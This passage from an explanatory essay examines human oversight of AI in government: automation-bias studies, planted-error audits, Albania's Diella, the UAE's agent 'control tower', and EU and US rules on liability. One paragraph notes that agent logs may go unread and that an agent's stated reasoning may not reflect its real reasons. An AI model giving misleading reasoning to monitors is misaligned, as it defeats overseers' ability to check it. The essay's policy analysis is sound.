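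However, officials do not always trust a machine more than a colleague. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, comparing advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert. People were no more likely to follow the algorithm. The last experiment took place shortly after a scandal over an algorithm that had helped to accuse innocent parents of benefit fraud, which may have made the civil servants wary, but the first two gave the same result. Some apparent trust in machines may be an ordinary willingness to accept advice, in which case a human assistant who was wrong as often would cause similar damage.

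#### Explanations

Having an AI explain its answers can make its mistakes more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people, who relied more on a model's answer when it came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave its sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

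Explanations help more when they make the answer quicker to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had an AI tell people which exit a maze led to. An explanation that made the route easy to check reduced people's reliance on wrong answers in hard mazes, which took a lot of work to trace alone, but made little difference in easy ones. For a benefits claim, this favours an AI that points to the payslip and the line of the regulation it used over one that writes three persuasive paragraphs. The duty to give reasons serves the claimant, so an explanation that satisfies it may still do little to help the approver check the decision.

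An office can also require approvers to form their own view before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several such designs with 199 participants and found that people relied less on wrong advice than they did with ordinary explanations. However, participants liked the most effective designs least. Deciding first also takes longer, so an office that bought an AI to save time will be tempted to drop the step.

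Airports deal with the same problem by inserting fictional weapons into the X-ray images their screeners watch. A benefits office could likewise add claims with known mistakes to the queue. If approvers caught 60 of 100 planted mistakes, the office could estimate that they miss about 40% of real ones. The planted mistakes would also keep approvers attentive.

### Albania's virtual minister

On 11 September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI called Diella as a member of his cabinet. Reuters, carried by The Express Tribune (2025), reported that Diella would manage and award all public tenders in which the government hires private companies, and Dawn (2025) reported that it would take "all decisions on public tenders". Rama promised that tenders would be 100% free of corruption.

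The government soon scaled back this promise. Within a week, it had Diella's avatar tell parliament that it was "not here to replace people, but to help them", according to Fortune (2025). By February 2026, El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) was quoting Rama as saying he was not delegating final decisions to Diella. According to an Albanian Government statement, the competent commission will make the final decision using information that Diella provides. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault describes a plan in which a procurement expert reviews Diella's recommendations at each stage before they become official.

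In November 2026 Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement. *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the government's account, published by its Media and Information Agency, says technology will support every step while people still make the decisions. Bidders will no longer have to collect documents, because Diella will draw them from more than 40 public registers. Diella will also oversee the drafting of technical requirements, calculation of price limits and evaluation of bids. Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni. He says in Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand, "contrary to what was said at the beginning".

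Diella works as an assistant on the government's website and had helped to issue 36,600 digital documents by September 2025, according to official figures in Dawn. But it had not yet started work on tenders in August 2026, when IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that it would "eventually" help to monitor state purchases. In November Rama said that the government was ready to start building the new electronic system. The starting date is unclear. The headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026), from 7 October, reports the economy minister as saying that AI would enter procurement within the autumn, while Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* gives her target as the autumn of the following year.

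It is not known how often Diella's recommendations will be wrong or how often the commission will overrule them. If Diella writes the requirements, sets the price limit and evaluates the bids, and the commission accepts nearly all its recommendations, Diella would be in effective control. Albania could test for this by publishing how often commissions depart from the recommendations.

The people around an AI can still be corrupt even if the AI takes no bribes. El País reports that prosecutors put the director and deputy director of the agency that built Diella under house arrest in a case that includes allegations of rigged tenders. These were accusations, not findings. But anyone who writes an AI's instructions, chooses its data or maintains its software has a new way to favour a bidder, and losing bidders would find this harder to detect than a telephone call to the commission.

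### The Emirates' two-year target

The United Arab Emirates set a much broader target in April 2026, when its cabinet announced that it would move half of the government's sectors and services to AI agents within two years. WAM, the state news agency, gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making" in *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026). The government would also judge its ministers partly by how fast they adopted the agents. That gives ministers a reason to hurry, and hurrying would make them reluctant to hire 83 approvers.

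The systems announced since then mostly advise. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes four agents that the government launched in May for procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. The customer-service agent, for example, finds information for the staff who answer the public. In September the cabinet unveiled an AI adviser made up of 32 assistants that analyse policies and make recommendations to ministers, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026).

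On 25 November 2026 the cabinet approved a strategy for AI agents and a shared platform, FedAI, on which federal bodies will build and run them. The target's wording had softened. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) refers to "models supported by Agentic AI" across half of operations, services and procedures, so a service in which an agent prepares a file and an official decides could count. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of a finance company, argues in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that the government can reach 50% if AI-assisted services count, but that questions of trust and accountability still hold back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

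Two days later the government named the first 17 companies and other partners that will supply FedAI (Gokulan, 2026, *UAE's next AI leap*). In the strategy, the government also promises to improve the quality and accuracy of its work by 90%. The announcement doesn't define this measure, but if it means removing nine in ten mistakes, an office that gets 1% of its decisions wrong would have to reduce that to 0.1%.

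Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, gives the fullest account of the safeguards in Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*. He says that every federal agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions and reasoning, and that people and other AI systems continuously audit these logs. The government judged about 30% of its services too risky for AI for now. Al Olama calls decisions that could affect someone's livelihood a "red line" for agents, and sees more room for autonomy in tasks such as renewing documents.

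The red line would keep agents from deciding most benefit claims. Its implications for the agents already launched are less clear, since a tax audit can ruin a small business and a lost contract can cost people their jobs. Both agents support officials, so they stay within the red line only as long as the officials actually make the decisions. The control tower is a form of monitoring and has the same limits. A log lets auditors reconstruct a bad decision, but it doesn't prevent one unless somebody reads it in time, and an agent's written reasoning may not be the real reason for its action.

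The Emirates have launched AI agents and approved a strategy, but there are no public figures for the agents' error rates or the share of decisions they make without an official. According to Novinata.bg's *ОАЕ разширяват използването на Agentic AI в държавното управление*, a Bulgarian report of a state news agency story, the completed first phase consisted of training staff, assessing services and choosing priorities, and some projects will go into operation in the next phase. This evidence does not yet contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that AI will spread slowly through work where mistakes have serious consequences.

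### What European and American rules require

The European Union's AI Act (2024) lists high-risk uses of AI, including systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits, and systems that help judges interpret facts and apply the law. The list also covers safety components used in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. It does not mention awarding public contracts or setting interest rates, so a system like Diella would not count as high-risk for awarding contracts, even inside the Union. A listed system can also be exempt if it does only narrow or preparatory work, unless it profiles people.

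Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely.

Another article requires the body using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act requires oversight in proportion to the risk, but generally does not require anyone to approve each decision. The office with 20,000 claims would therefore have to justify its number of reviewers, and a regulator could disagree. The duty to remain aware of automation bias is probably the weakest of the five, because the doctors in Pakistan had been trained on it and still followed bad advice. A regulator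 would learn more by asking how many planted mistakes the reviewers catch.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them, except when the system is used in critical infrastructure. This roughly matches what each case requires, since a claimant needs to know why her payment stopped, while a power station only needs a clear instruction.

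The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make the systems they were already using comply. A benefits office could therefore start using an AI system well before Article 14 applies to it.

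Europe's older General Data Protection Regulation already restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where it permits them, it generally requires safeguards, such as a chance to have a human review the decision. An organisation does not necessarily avoid this rule by having a person merely sign off. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the European Court of Justice held that a credit agency's computer-generated score could itself be an automated decision if the lender relied on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply if a procurement commission nearly always accepted an AI's ranking of individual bidders, but not if the bidders were companies, because the regulation protects only people.

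In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for federal agencies using AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them, train the people who oversee them and, where appropriate, give those affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement. Because the memorandum is an instruction within the government, it gives the people affected little they could enforce in court.

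### Who answers for a decision nobody foresaw

When Rama presented Diella, the opposition asked whom the police would arrest if it made a mistake or helped a fraud, and suggested the programmer. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had put the problem in general terms in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004):

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee its behaviour and control it.
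2. A machine that learns as it works may behave in ways that neither its makers nor its operators can foresee or control.
3. So neither is responsible for the harm that results from such behaviour.
4. The machine can't take the blame either, so nobody is responsible.

If the argument is right, creative AI makes the gap wider, because people use it precisely for results they did not foresee.

The first premise requires too much foresight. The office with 20,000 claims a day can't predict which claimants its AI will treat wrongly tomorrow. But if it has measured an error rate of 1%, it knows to expect about 200. It chose to accept those errors, and it can answer for that choice and for how it treats the people affected. If it never measured the error rate, it can answer for that too.

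English law reached a similar position long before computers. A mill owner, John Rylands, had contractors build a reservoir. The water broke through old mine shafts that he did not know about and flooded his neighbour's mine. The House of Lords held in 1868 that he had to pay, although he had not been careless, because he had brought something dangerous onto his land for his own purposes. In *Cambridge Water* in 1993, it limited this liability to kinds of damage the defendant could have foreseen, even if he could not have foreseen the particular accident.

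Because of that limit, the argument for a gap still has some force. An AI that refuses valid claims causes a familiar kind of harm, but an open-ended system might cause a kind that nobody had thought of. Even so, whoever gives such a system power over people's homes or electricity knows that its behaviour may go beyond anything they have tested. They can be at fault for taking that risk, much as a chemist can be at fault for pouring an unidentified liquid into a reservoir.

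Owing compensation for harm is also different from deserving blame for it. Suppose an agency tests an AI thoroughly, limits what it can do, watches it closely and still harms someone through a very rare error. The agency should compensate the victim, but it would be unfair to punish the official in charge. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) separate these questions in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, and add that officials may be unable to explain to the public what happened. Compensation does not provide that explanation. An institution can reduce this problem by using systems whose decisions it can reconstruct, or by keeping opaque systems away from decisions it must justify.

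In practice the blame may fall on the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the human nearest to it, even if that person had little control. After the death in Arizona, prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The woman in the driver's seat pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had looked away from the road, but Uber had decided how the car would brake and how many people would be in it.

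Both governments have answered the opposition's question. DW reports that Rama holds direct responsibility for Diella, and Al Olama says that the institution that deploys an agent is responsible if it harms a citizen. Responsibility belongs there because a prime minister or a ministry can stop a system, which an approver usually can't do. But someone must still be able to hold them accountable. Albanian voters can remove Rama, at least in principle, and prosecutors have shown that they will investigate his government. In the Emirates, where the federal council is mainly advisory, it is less clear who could hold a ministry accountable. A ministry also pays compensation from public money, so its minister may lose nothing when an agent does harm, while missing the adoption target could count against him.

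Before an institution switches an AI on, it can settle part of the question of responsibility by naming an official who can suspend the AI and must publish its error rate. The people who approve the AI's decisions would still be responsible for reading each claim carefully. At two minutes a claim, each approver signs 240 decisions a day, and the named official would have to justify that workload.
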